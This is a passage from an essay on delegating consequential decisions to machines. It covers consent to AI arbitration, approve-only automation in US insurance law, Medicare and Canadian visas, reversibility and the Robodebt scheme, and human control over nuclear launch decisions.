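Two building firms with lawyers can agree in advance to use an AI arbitrator. Consent is much weaker when a phone company puts the same clause on page 14 of its terms. The customer probably hasn't read it, other companies may use the same terms, and refusing means going without a phone. Travers Smith expects consumer contracts to be good candidates for AI arbitration, although the association has not announced this.

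American courts often enforce arbitration clauses in standard-form contracts, so a clause like this might be legally binding. Morally, agreeing to it shows that the customer wanted a phone, and perhaps that she accepted some risk of losing a dispute, but hardly that she chose a machine to decide it. EU data law is stricter, since its consent exception requires explicit consent. It would be better to ask the customer after a dispute arises, when she knows what is at stake, and to offer a human arbitrator at the same price. The association's rules already let the responding party decline at that stage.

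### Could a defendant choose a machine?

Defendants in US federal courts can already give up a jury and have a judge decide alone, but only if the prosecution agrees and the court approves. A similar rule could let a defendant choose a machine. Susienka, who defends human judges, accepts that perhaps people mistreated by biased courts should have that option.

A defendant's consent would remove his own complaint about the machine, but a criminal trial also affects other people. If the machine wrongly acquitted 10% of guilty defendants and human courts only 5%, guilty defendants would have a good reason to choose the machine, and their victims would bear much of the harm. An agreement between two building firms to let a machine decide carries more weight because the firms mostly risk their own money.

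The choice may also be less free than it looks. Suppose a man will be held in jail until his trial and faces a six-month sentence if convicted. He can have a machine trial tomorrow or a human trial in eight months. Even if the machine is certain to convict him, he will be free two months sooner than if he waits for a human court to acquit him. Guilty pleas already create this kind of pressure, but a court that offered machine trials as a way around its own delays could not claim that defendants had freely chosen them. It would need to offer a human trial about as quickly, or release defendants while they wait.

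Consent supports delegation most strongly when the decision mainly affects the people who agree to it and they can refuse without serious hardship. This is true of some arbitration and much elective medicine, but not of decisions affecting pedestrians near self-driving cars, most credit applicants, or patients whose hospital never told them about the software. A lack of consent is a much weaker argument against delegation, because defendants don't consent to being judged by humans either.

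## Does it matter whether the machine grants or refuses?

Few people would withhold consent from a machine that could only grant their requests. Some rules therefore allow approve-only automation, in which a machine may grant a request but must send every possible refusal to a human. The clearest examples come from American health insurance and Canadian visas. If the difference between granting and refusing matters as much as these rules imply, courts and armies might also be able to let machines decide on one outcome and leave the other to humans.

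### What the insurance laws require

American health insurers often review whether a treatment is medically necessary and require doctors to get approval before providing it. In 2023 a class action accused UnitedHealth of using an algorithm to cut off payments for patients' rehabilitation. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1120* (2024) cites this case, among others, as background to a new state law. Three insurers' associations opposed the bill unless legislators removed its requirement that a clinician have the final say.

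Under the enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), an AI tool "shall not deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. The law does not expressly permit machines to approve care. The law's next sentence reserves any "determination of medical necessity" for a licensed clinician, and an approval is arguably such a determination. Insurers that automate approvals can point to another provision, under which only clinicians may deny a request but other staff may approve one.

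RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) reports that more than a dozen states now have rules on AI in these decisions. Some require a human for every refusal, while others only forbid refusals based solely on an algorithm. The table draws on the American Medical Association's *State Legislative Activity* (2025) for the 2025 laws and National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) for the later ones.

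| Law | Human role in a refusal | Machine's role in a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 (2024) | A licensed clinician must decide | May not deny, delay or modify care |
| Texas SB 815 (2025) | A human must decide, in effect | May not make the refusal "wholly or partly" |
| Arizona HB 2175 (2025) | The medical director must review each one | May recommend, but not as the only basis |
| Nebraska LB 77 (2025) | The AI clause does not specify one | May not be the sole basis |
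| Washington SB 5395 (June 2026) | A licensed clinician must decide | May not be the sole basis |
| Iowa HF 2635 (July 2026) | A qualified reviewer or clinical peer must decide | May do the first review, but not be the sole basis |
| Georgia SB 444 (January 2027) | A human review must come first, with a clinical peer taking part | May take part, but not override the peer |
| Utah SB 319 (January 2027) | Whoever refuses must use independent medical judgment | May recommend, but not as the only basis |

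A ban on refusals based solely on an algorithm is weaker than a rule requiring human review before any refusal. Under the ban, an insurer could combine an AI score with a fixed limit of, say, six physiotherapy sessions, and argue that the score was not the only basis. No human would have judged the case, so the insurer would still have delegated the decision. Short descriptions of a law can leave out this difference. The title of Georgia's bill, as listed by BillTrack50, mentions only decisions "based solely on" AI, but the law requires a human review before any refusal.

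Several of the laws also cover partial refusals, such as when an insurer approves ten days of rehabilitation after the doctor asked for thirty. California's ban on modifying care covers this, as does Iowa's rule on downgrading a request. A law taking effect in January 2028 requires a person to make or review each decision to "downcode", which means paying for a cheaper service than the one the doctor billed, according to Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026).

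### Medicare's pilot

Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, began testing a similar rule in six states in January 2026. In the pilot, called WISeR, private technology companies review requests for selected services, such as steroid injections for back pain. A human clinician must review every refusal, which "cannot be performed solely by technology", according to *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. The agency wants "auto-approvals" wherever possible.

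The companies' pay works against this safeguard. They earn a share of the money Medicare saves when a refusal stands, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*. The agency audits their decisions and takes back the payment if a patient or doctor wins an appeal. But the digital-rights group EFF (2026), which sued for the pilot's records, found that a low quality score reduces a company's payments by only 5–10%. Two companies refused over 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one refused more than it approved. These figures do not show how many refusals were wrong, or how much AI influenced them.

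The pilot may not last. Hanson (2026) reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that the law currently funding it expires on 11 December, although the Senate voted 46–50 in July against taking up a resolution to repeal the pilot.

### Canadian visas

Canada's immigration department, IRCC, uses approve-only tools for visitor visas and some other applications. IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* explains that such a tool approves the eligibility of routine applicants and sends everyone else to an officer. It never refuses anyone or recommends a refusal. Even for routine applicants, an officer does the security and criminal checks and makes the final decision. The department has therefore delegated only one step of the approval, and an officer can overturn the tool's finding on that step.

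IRCC has gone further in two other programmes. According to its *Uses of technology across the department*, software can make the whole approval decision for the electronic travel authorisation that many visitors need before flying to Canada, and for a temporary scheme for Ukrainians fleeing the war.

In 2022 the department reported that its tool let it assess routine visitor visa applications 87% faster (IRCC (2022)), which would cut a ten-minute assessment to about 80 seconds. Routine applicants include some people whose visits Canada approved in the past ten years.

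### Why refusals might need a human

One justification for these rules is that harming people is worse than failing to benefit them. Most of us think it is worse to take $1,000 from a stranger than not to give him $1,000. But whether a refusal harms someone depends on what she was already entitled to. A patient who has paid for insurance loses something she is owed when the insurer wrongly refuses to pay. A tourist usually has no right to enter Canada, so refusing her a visa looks more like withholding a benefit. The justification is therefore weaker for visas than for insurance, yet Canada's rule is stricter than Nebraska's.

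If a wrongful refusal is a serious harm, that favours whichever decision-maker, human or machine, makes fewer wrongful refusals. Like any rise in the stakes, it increases both H and M, which measure how morally bad it is to leave the decision to a human and to a machine, so it is not by itself a reason to prefer a human.

Another justification concerns who pays for mistakes. If an insurer with 100,000 members wrongly approves a $5,000 scan, each member loses five cents. If it wrongly refuses one, a single patient pays $5,000 or goes without. This is a good reason to refuse only when fairly certain, but it applies to clinicians as much as to machines.

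Wrongful approvals can also harm patients as well as waste money. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) cites a 2019 study linking treatment by providers later prosecuted for fraud or abuse to as many as 6,700 premature deaths among Medicare patients. This shows that a patient can be worse off for getting what her doctor requested, but not how dangerous a typical wrongful approval is, because most needless treatment is not fraudulent.

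The best justification is that people who get what they asked for rarely need reasons or an appeal. When a Californian insurer refuses, delays or changes treatment, it must explain its clinical reasons and how to file a grievance, and give the doctor a direct telephone number for the professional responsible. When it approves a request, it only has to specify what it has approved. If a machine is worse than a clinician at explaining or reconsidering a decision, this matters mainly for refusals. Susienka's claim that someone should bear the weight of a decision also applies most naturally to bad news. Using M to refuse therefore has a drawback that using it to approve mostly lacks, so the difference is relevant to delegation.

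An approve-only machine has a drawback: its mistakes are less likely to come to light, because people who are wrongly approved seldom complain, while those who are wrongly refused often do. Anyone who uses one needs to check a random sample of its approvals.

### How many wrongful refusals does it prevent?

Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests, of which 800 are warranted. Its reviewers wrongly refuse 5% of the warranted requests, or 40. The insurer introduces a tool that approves 700 requests, ten of them wrongly. The tool has therefore approved 690 warranted requests, which leaves 110 among the 300 that go to the reviewers. Wrongful refusals fall if the reviewers refuse fewer than 40 of those 110, or about 36%.

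| How reviewers treat the 110 warranted requests | Wrongful refusals | Change |
|---|---|---|
| They refuse 5%, their old average | 5 or 6 | About 34 fewer |
| They refuse the same 40 people as before | 40 | None |
| They become suspicious and refuse half | 55 | 15 more |

The middle row is quite plausible. A tool that approves only easy cases may approve only people whom reviewers would have approved anyway. If all 40 mistakes were already among the 110 harder cases, the tool saves time but prevents no wrongful refusals.

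Reviewers may become suspicious because the mix of requests has changed. In the past, 80% of the requests they saw were warranted, but now 37% are. Suppose a file contains a vague doctor's letter, which is three times as common in unwarranted requests as in warranted ones. The chance that the request is warranted used to be 57%, and with the new mix it appears to be only 16%. This inference is reasonable, but if the tool held the request back because of that same letter, the reviewer is counting the letter against the patient twice.

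The insurer could reduce this danger by secretly adding to the reviewers' pile 100 requests that the tool would have approved. About 52% of the requests in the pile would then be warranted, and a reviewer could no longer infer that the tool would not have approved a particular patient's request. The insurer would also learn how often its reviewers refuse requests that the tool would approve. But those 100 patients would have to wait longer.

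The time saved could also go to the harder cases. A team that spends two minutes on each of 1,000 requests could spend six minutes and 40 seconds on each if only 300 were left to review. If the insurer lays off 70% of the team instead, the harder cases get no more attention than before.

Wrongful approvals matter as well. If the reviewers would have caught all ten of the tool's wrongful approvals, using the tool adds ten wrongful approvals, while reducing wrongful refusals by up to 34 in the best case and not at all in the middle case.

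Canada tries to prevent suspicion by not telling officers the tool's rules or its analysis of a file. But an officer who has to assess someone's eligibility can still guess that the tool did not approve it. Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, an immigration lawyer quoted in New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, argues that officers look for reasons to refuse a file once it has been flagged as high-risk. She has seen such language in officers' notes only a handful of times among thousands of cases, so her evidence is limited.

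### When a yes to one person is a no to another

Approving one request harms other applicants if there isn't enough for everyone. The British formula for allocating donor livers never refuses a patient, but each offer to one patient leaves another waiting.

A fixed supply also changes the insurance example. Suppose the 1,000 requests are for 750 places in public housing. The tool fills 700 places on the first day, which leaves 50 for the 110 people whose warranted requests are still waiting for a human. At least 60 of them will get nothing. With 800 warranted requests for 750 places, some people had to miss out. But the tool has ensured that they are mostly people whose circumstances were hard for it to assess, and no human compared them with the 700 who got places.

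Even when supply isn't fixed, a tool that only approves can discriminate. Oakland Privacy, a group that supported California's bill, argued that physicians should supervise denials because software may rely on biased data or outdated medical research. Those faults would affect approvals too. If the tool is better at identifying warranted requests from white patients than from Black patients, it will approve more of the white patients at once and send more of the Black patients to the queue.

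Canada's rule about previous visits could have a similar effect, though this has not been established. If officers used to refuse applicants from one country too readily, fewer people from that country would now qualify for the fast route. The immigration lawyer Yameena Ansari told New Canadian Media that applicants have no formal way to challenge how the system sorted them, so anyone affected would struggle to find out.

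### Waiting as a refusal

A patient in pain may not care whether her insurer has refused treatment or has yet to reply. California, Nebraska and Iowa recognise this by restricting the use of AI to delay care as well as to deny it. But when a tool can only approve requests, the people it does not approve must wait for a human. They wait longer than those it approved, but perhaps no longer than they would have without it, so whether the tool has delayed them depends on which comparison is used.

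*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines how visa applicants experience this wait. It compares official documents about Canada's visitor-visa tool with 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums on immigration. The government's assessment rated the tool's effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because the tool automates only positive decisions. But applicants described delays that disrupted weddings, jobs and family visits. One pregnant woman, whose parents had already been refused visas, wanted them with her when the baby arrived in November.

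Das and colleagues argue that the tool mostly speeds up routine cases, while applicants with complicated ones keep waiting. That seems likely, but the study cannot show that the tool made anyone's wait longer or their refusal more likely. Only about 5% of the posts were in the groups specifically about visitor visas, and people who are waiting or have been refused have more reason to post. If officers spend the time they save on complicated cases, those applicants could benefit too.

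The Medicare pilot gives stronger evidence of harm from waiting, because it introduced a review for many services that had not required one. At the University of Washington's hospitals, approvals that used to take one day for urgent cases and three for standard ones were taking 15–20 days in April, according to the Office of Senator Cantwell. Almost 100 patients there were waiting for steroid injections. EFF found one request that had gone unanswered for 83 days.

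Some of these delays had little to do with caution about refusals. Innovaccer, the company reviewing requests in Ohio, warned before the launch that its software was unfinished and planned to approve every request until the software was ready. Ohio doctors still complained of long waits, and one reported cases that had been pending for more than a month and a half.

Deadlines can help. California gives insurers five business days to decide an ordinary request and 72 hours to decide an urgent one. A stricter rule would treat a request as approved if no human had refused it in time. An insurer that delayed too long would then have to pay for the treatment, though it might respond by refusing doubtful requests just before the deadline.

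### Refusals that nobody reads

The safeguard also fails if the human signs whatever the machine sends. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused over 300,000 payment requests in two months, after a program flagged a mismatch between the diagnosis and the test or treatment. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request. Cigna replied that these reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care. But a patient may then have to pay the bill, and no one can judge a medical claim in 1.2 seconds. Cigna had delegated the decisions to the program, even though a doctor formally made each refusal.

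The Canadian evidence is less clear. Ziaie Moayyed points to internal figures suggesting that officers spend under two minutes on average on each temporary resident application. Officers could still be reviewing refusals carefully. If they spent one minute on the easiest 80% of files and five minutes on the rest, the average would be 1.8 minutes. To assess the safeguard, we would need to know how long officers spend on refusals alone.

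Early figures from the Medicare pilot in Texas suggest that human review can change many decisions. About 62% of requests were approved at first, and 84% after physicians reviewed the rest, according to Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026). Physicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests that had not passed the first stage, so they were evidently not just signing refusals. However, the figures cover only a short period in one state and do not show how many of the remaining refusals were right.

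Arizona and Utah require "independent medical judgment", which is sensible but hard to enforce because a regulator cannot observe a reviewer's thoughts. Washington's law is easier to check, since it requires the clinician to consider the doctor's recommendation, the patient's history and her individual circumstances, and requires insurers to report what percentage of their refusals were made with AI assistance. Regulators could also ask how long reviewers spend on refusals and how often they reverse the tool's assessment. If reviewers spend only a few seconds per case and rarely reverse the tool, that would be strong evidence that they aren't judging the cases themselves.

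### Release but not detain

A court could adopt the same approach by letting a machine release defendants before trial but sending anyone it would detain to a judge. Kentucky has done something similar since 2017. Court staff there can release many people charged with minor, nonviolent offences without consulting a judge if their risk scores are low enough.

Mistakes in bail decisions don't fall only on defendants who are refused, because a wrong release can harm someone else. When an insurer approves an unnecessary scan, thousands of members share the cost. When a court releases a defendant who then attacks his former partner, she bears most of the harm. The arguments about reasons and appeals seem to fit bail, since a released defendant is unlikely to demand a hearing, but his former partner may well want to know why he was free.

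If a machine releases 60 defendants whom judges would have jailed, and 2% of them commit a violent crime before trial, it spares 60 people jail but allows about one extra violent crime. Many people would accept that trade-off, partly because the state itself inflicts the harm of jail but only fails to prevent a released defendant's crime. But the same reasoning should lead judges to release more people, so it does not show that a machine should make the decision.

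Whether to let a machine grant release depends on whether it is better than judges at identifying the people who are safe to release. Predictions from New York suggested that an algorithm could do this better, though simpler scores have done less well elsewhere. If the machine can only approve release, a judge still hears everyone who may lose their freedom. But a judge who knows that the machine has released the easy cases may assume that everyone left is dangerous.

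### Call off but not start an attack

In war, the equivalent rule would let a machine call off an attack but never start one. An officer would choose the target, and the machine could stop the strike if it detected children, or soldiers trying to surrender. Since the machine could not choose anyone to kill, the rule would avoid the objection that intended killing requires someone who understands what they are doing. It might also restore some of the mercy that Leveringhaus thinks autonomous weapons would remove. At Minab, such a machine might have recognised the school, but only if its information was more recent than the officers'.

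Officers might become less careful if they expected the machine to catch their mistakes. Suppose that, without the machine, 10 of every 100 strikes would wrongly hit civilians. A machine that caught 80% of these would leave two. Officers would have to order more than 50 wrongful strikes out of every 100 before the results were worse than without the machine. If the machine caught only 30%, 15 wrongful strikes out of every 100 would be enough to make the results worse.

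Holding fire can also be dangerous. If the machine wrongly calls off an attack on a rocket launcher, the rockets may kill people in a nearby town who had no say in the matter. For a ship's Phalanx gun, wrongly holding fire could be the deadliest error, as the 37 deaths on the Stark suggest. Enemies might also learn what makes the machine call off an attack and imitate it, for example by putting children's clothes outside a weapons store.

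The rule therefore suits planned strikes much better than defence against an incoming missile, because in a planned strike the officer can look again and attack later. If an army let the officer overrule the machine whenever a threat seemed urgent, the machine would only be giving a warning, and an officer confident enough to order the strike might be confident enough to ignore the warning.

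## Does it matter whether the decision can be undone?

An officer who calls off a planned strike can usually order it again the next day, but nobody can undo a strike that has killed someone. One popular rule therefore lets machines make reversible decisions and reserves irreversible ones for humans. UNESCO comes close to this rule in its 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI. It asks for a final human decision wherever the effects are "irreversible or difficult to reverse", and adds that people should generally not cede life-and-death decisions to AI. Global Partners Digital (2021), a human rights group, thought this too weak and wanted humans involved wherever AI might produce legal effects, which would include many decisions that an appeal can reverse.

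The parity objection is that a surgeon's fatal mistake is as final as a machine's. Like any rise in the stakes, finality increases the moral drawbacks of leaving the decision to a human (H) and of leaving it to a machine (M), so by itself it is a reason to choose whichever makes fewer fatal errors.

Doctors already break the rule against letting machines make irreversible decisions when they implant defibrillators, whose mistakes can kill. Waiting for a human to decide would usually be just as irreversible. The rule also differs from approve-only automation, which lets machines approve requests but not refuse them. An insurer that refuses an operation today can approve it next week, but a surgeon cannot put back a healthy organ removed after a wrongful approval.

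Irreversibility is a reason to prefer a human decision-maker only if it affects humans and machines differently. This could be the case if a machine's errors were harder to repair than a person's, or if they spread further before anyone could stop them.

### Undoing a decision and withdrawing the delegation

Undoing a decision means putting the person it affected roughly where she would have been without it. This is different from withdrawing the delegation, which only stops the machine from making further decisions. A hospital can withdraw the delegation by switching off a faulty diagnostic program, but this does not undo the needless surgery that patients had because of the program's errors.

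| Decision | Can people undo it? | Can they take the next one away from the machine? |
|---|---|---|
| Loan refusal | Often, if they act quickly | Yes |
| Jail before trial | No, they can only end it | Yes |
| Mistaken trades | Some of them, by cancelling trades | Yes, by halting trading |
| Defibrillator shock | No | Yes, a doctor can reprogram the device |
| Attack by a submarine that is out of contact | No | Not until it makes contact |
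| Automatic nuclear retaliation | No | Only before it launches |

Making a delegation easy to withdraw takes more than an off switch. Someone has to notice the fault and be willing to act on it, and there must be people who can take over the work. For example, a hospital that dismissed its radiologists two years ago can't quickly return the work of reading scans to them.

### A hidden fault in 100,000 cases

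Suppose an agency's human staff must decide 100,000 cases, and each decision has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The staff will make about 5,000 errors, and the total will rarely differ from that by more than 150.

A machine could handle the same 100,000 cases with an error rate of 1%, but there is a 3% chance that it has a hidden fault that makes it wrong 60% of the time. The errors from such a fault would be correlated, because the same fault would affect case after case. The expected number of errors is 0.97 × 1,000 + 0.03 × 60,000, or 2,770, which is far fewer than the staff's 5,000. If the machine does have the fault, however, it makes 60,000 errors.

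Now suppose the agency catches the fault after 5,000 cases and gives the remaining 95,000 to its staff. The machine has made 3,000 errors by then, and the staff make another 4,750.

| Who decides | Errors |
|---|---|
| Human staff | 5,000 |
| Machine without the fault | 1,000 |
| Machine with the fault, never caught | 60,000 |
| Machine with the fault, caught after 5,000 cases | 7,750 |
| Machine, average if nobody would catch the fault | 2,770 |
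| Machine, average if the agency would catch it after 5,000 cases | About 1,200 |

The agency can also tolerate more doubt about the machine if it can withdraw the delegation. The machine is better on average only if the chance of a fault is below about 7% when nobody would catch the fault, but that limit rises to about 59% when the agency would catch it after 5,000 cases. An agency seldom knows the chance of a hidden fault in a new system, so it has good reason to care more about noticing faults early than about estimating that chance precisely.

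A 60% error rate would be obvious from 20 decisions if the agency could tell which ones were wrong. The fault goes unnoticed for 5,000 cases only if errors take a long time to show, as they do when a scan misses a slow-growing cancer.

If each error is a death, the machine still does better on average, even if nobody would catch the fault. An agency could still prefer its staff because it considers 60,000 deaths from one cause worse than 60,000 separate deaths. But for the staff to come out ahead, the agency would have to consider the disaster as bad as about 134,000 separate deaths. That weighting is reasonable for a disaster from which a society might not recover, but hard to justify for 60,000 wrong parking fines.

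When decisions can be undone, a machine's correlated errors may even be easier to repair than human errors. A bank that finds a fault in its program can rerun all 100,000 applications and write to everyone affected. If its loan officers have made 5,000 unrelated mistakes, each affected applicant has to notice the mistake and complain. If a fifth of them do, and all succeed, 4,000 mistakes remain. When decisions can't be undone, finding the common cause doesn't help the people already harmed. Reversibility therefore matters to delegation because it changes how M compares with H.

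### Fewer wrongs or more repair?

Eggert sees value in putting wrongs right, but she says that keeping wrongs repairable can conflict with reducing harm. She counts punishment as well as compensation as repair, so a responsibility gap would be a reason against letting machines harm people.

The conflict arises when the machine would do less harm. Suppose human decisions would wrongly injure 5,000 people, all of whom would be compensated, while a machine would wrongly injure 1,000, none of whom would be. Choosing the humans means injuring 4,000 more people so that the injured can be compensated. Eggert objects that this uses people as a means of ensuring that wrongs are repaired. It also gets the order of importance wrong. Compensation matters because people have a right not to be harmed, and that right gives us more reason to prevent injuries than to compensate for them. She thinks preventing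 wrongs should come first, but she does not settle how much weight repair deserves, which she expects to vary by case.

One version of the preference for repair isn't perverse, because it counts the harm that remains after compensation. If compensation makes up for 90% of each injury, the human decisions leave as much uncompensated harm as 500 injuries and the machine's leave 1,000, so the humans are the better choice. This reasoning works for lost wages and damaged cars, but compensation makes up for almost none of the harm of a death, so for deaths the comparison again depends on how many people die.

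The government could also remove the conflict by compensating the machine's victims. Eggert notes that compensation, unlike punishment, does not require anyone to be morally responsible. If a fund paid all 1,000 victims, the remaining harm would equal that of 100 injuries, and the machine would again be better.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme suggests that a wrongful debt can be hard to undo, even though the government can return the money. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used an automated method to look for people who had been overpaid welfare. The system took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then claimed benefits for six months with no income, would seem to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. She would then have to prove that she had not, or face a debt.

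The Robodebt scheme affected about 450,000 people, according to the Deniliquin Pastoral Times' *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. A Royal Commission, Australia's highest form of public inquiry, later called it a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in Women's Agenda's *Government reaches $475 million settlement with Robodebt victims*.

People chose the formula, and a clerk applying it by hand would have made the same mistake. But staff had been starting about 20,000 reviews a year, while the automated system could start that many in a week. A clerk might also have asked for payslips before sending a demand.

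The Australian government could have withdrawn the Robodebt delegation at any time, but complaints from the people affected were not enough, and the scheme ended only after a court challenge. The Daily Aus' *Govt makes $475 million settlement for Robodebt victims* reports the commission's finding that some senior officials knew the scheme was probably unlawful and covered this up. The agency in the worked example, by contrast, stops using its machine as soon as it finds the fault.

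Undoing the debts took much longer. Because one formula had produced them, the government could identify most of the people it owed. In 2020 it announced refunds for 470,000 debts. Reuters' *Australia agrees to record $309m payout to victims of illegal debt recovery* (2025) puts the total cost of repayment and compensation at A$2.4 billion.

Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* sets out the timetable for the latest compensation. People in a class action shared about A$112 million in 2022. Their lawyers appealed after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, and in June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million. Divided equally among the about 125,000 registered claimants, that would be A$3,800 each. Those who accept a fixed sum should receive it by March 2027, but payments based on an individual assessment will start only in mid-2028, about 13 years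 after the scheme began. The government will also pay up to A$60 million to assess claims and distribute the money.

Some of the harm could not be undone. People went without food, and the Royal Commission linked the scheme to at least three suicides. When the judge approved the settlement, he thanked two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving Robodebt notices.

Robodebt therefore weakens the case for letting machines make any decision that can be reversed. A decision that could be undone in a week may do permanent damage if undoing it takes five years. Anyone who defends a delegation by arguing that its errors are reversible should have to say who will find the errors, how soon, and what will happen to the people affected in the meantime.

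### A refused loan and a month in jail

If a bank wrongly refuses a mortgage and reverses the decision within two days, the applicant may still get the house. After six months somebody else will be living there, and if prices have risen by 5%, a similar home that was $400,000 will cost her $20,000 more. The bank can pay her the difference, but she may have wanted that particular house.

If a court wrongly jails someone for 30 days, releasing her ends the detention but doesn't undo it. Money may replace her wages, but it can't give her back the month, and she may have lost her job in the first week.

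A bank could therefore let a machine refuse loans if a human promptly reviewed the cases of people who objected. A court would have far less time to review a machine's decision to detain someone. In the United States, police can often arrest someone without a warrant, but a judge must generally review the grounds within 48 hours. A similar deadline could limit the harm from machine-ordered detention if the court had enough judges to meet it. But the deadline would not be evidence that the machine chose the right people, and a judge who wrongly confirmed its decisions would prolong the harm.

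### Nuclear launch

Nobody can recall a nuclear missile in flight, and there may be no later case in which to apply what we learn from a mistake. If the 3% fault in the worked example caused a false launch, switching off the machine afterwards would prevent very little of the harm.

Governments mostly agree that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects statements from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea. In May 2026 the United States promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and carrying out the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain has promised "human political control" at all times, and France joined Britain and the United States in a similar commitment in 2022. China affirmed the principle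 jointly with the United States in 2024. India said in February 2026 that such decisions would remain under human control, and Pakistan supports the principle.

Russia says human involvement and judgment play "a decisive role". That wording might allow a system that launches by itself once Russia's leaders have switched it on, because their judgment would have been decisive at that point. The American promise is harder to reconcile with such a system, since it also covers carrying out the decision.

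No treaty binds the nuclear powers to these national statements. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) finds little clarity about what states mean by terms such as "human control". A UN General Assembly resolution of December 2025 urged nuclear-armed states to declare that their command systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". A year later, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons also called for human control, but all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted their conference (95.5 WSB, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, 2026).

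A human can also be in the loop without exercising much judgment. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, worries about leaders having minutes to choose from a list of responses drawn up by an algorithm. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, add that AI could overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis. Kimball would keep early-warning AI physically disconnected from launch authority and ban software that picks nuclear targets.

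### The case for automatic retaliation

Two American defence writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued in 2019 that the United States may need an automated system for responding to a nuclear attack. As *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) summarises their reasoning, new weapons such as hypersonic missiles leave less time to respond, so an enemy may be tempted to attack if it thinks it can destroy the American leadership before anyone orders retaliation. If retaliation is certain, the enemy cannot hope to prevent it by attacking first. On this view, automation is valuable because nobody can reverse the decision.

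The Soviet Union built something similar, known as Dead Hand or Perimeter. Once switched on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion, then checked whether it could still reach the leadership. If it could not, it passed launch authority to an officer in a bunker. A person still had to decide whether to fire, so the system is an imperfect precedent for delegating a launch to a machine.

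Automation may also make threats more believable. A leader who threatens a nuclear strike may be bluffing, since carrying it out could get his own country destroyed, but a computer will do what its program requires. Schwartz and Horowitz compare automating the launch to throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken. They tested the idea on 800 members of the British public with a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens a nuclear strike if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against its forces. People put the chance of a strike about 12 percentage points higher when a computer would launch it than when Vladimir Putin would decide. The share strongly opposed to defying the threat rose from 10.9% with Putin deciding to 20% with the computer.

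Two further studies, one with 117 British members of parliament, gave the idea some support, though the results were not fully consistent. Survey answers are also weak evidence of what a government would do in a real crisis.

The experiment also gives a reason to fear such systems, because the country making the threat was the aggressor. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) warn that automation could help a state seize territory as well as defend its own, and they do not recommend it for either purpose.

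Even for defence, the gain from automation has to exceed the added risk of a false launch. Suppose automation cut the yearly chance of a nuclear attack from 0.2% to 0.1%. If a false launch is as bad as an attack, the system would have to cause fewer than one false launch per 1,000 years to be worth having. To be 95% confident of that from its record alone, we would need about 3,000 years without a false launch.

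The gain is probably small for countries that have other ways to guarantee retaliation. Submarines hidden at sea can survive a first strike. Each British prime minister writes letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The prime minister decides in advance, as the programmer of an automatic system would, but a commander still has to be convinced that the attack happened.

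### What the false alarms show

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and did not pass it on as a real attack. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He was right, and the system had probably mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches.

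American warning systems also produced false alarms. In 1979, a training program made it look as if a large Soviet attack was under way, and in 1980 a faulty computer chip produced reports of thousands of missiles. Each time, officers compared the warning with data from other sensors and found no attack.

Three cases are very little evidence about how reliable people are. Someone who believed half of all false alarms would still recognize three in a row one time in eight. The sample is also biased, because if a false alarm had led to nuclear war, there might be nobody left to study it.

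The cases also don't show that every machine would have launched. A program could have made the same comparison with other sensors in 1979 and 1980. Petrov's reasoning would have been harder to program in advance, though a modern language model might well notice that a first strike with only five missiles would be strange. People can also make a scare worse. The Soviet Union had a computer program that estimated the risk of an American attack, and officials fed it mainly data that fitted their fears. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, this contributed to another scare in 1983, during a NATO exercise.

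A rule requiring human approval doesn't depend on people being very reliable. If an automatic system would launch on every false alarm, a person who believed half of them would still prevent half of the false launches. Requiring approval might also delay or prevent retaliation after a real attack, but that matters less to a country whose submarines could retaliate later. The rule no longer protects against false alarms if officers come to trust the machine so completely that they approve a launch whenever it reports an attack. An officer whose system has been right for 20 years may find it much harder to doubt an alarm than Petrov, whose system was new and had flaws he knew about.
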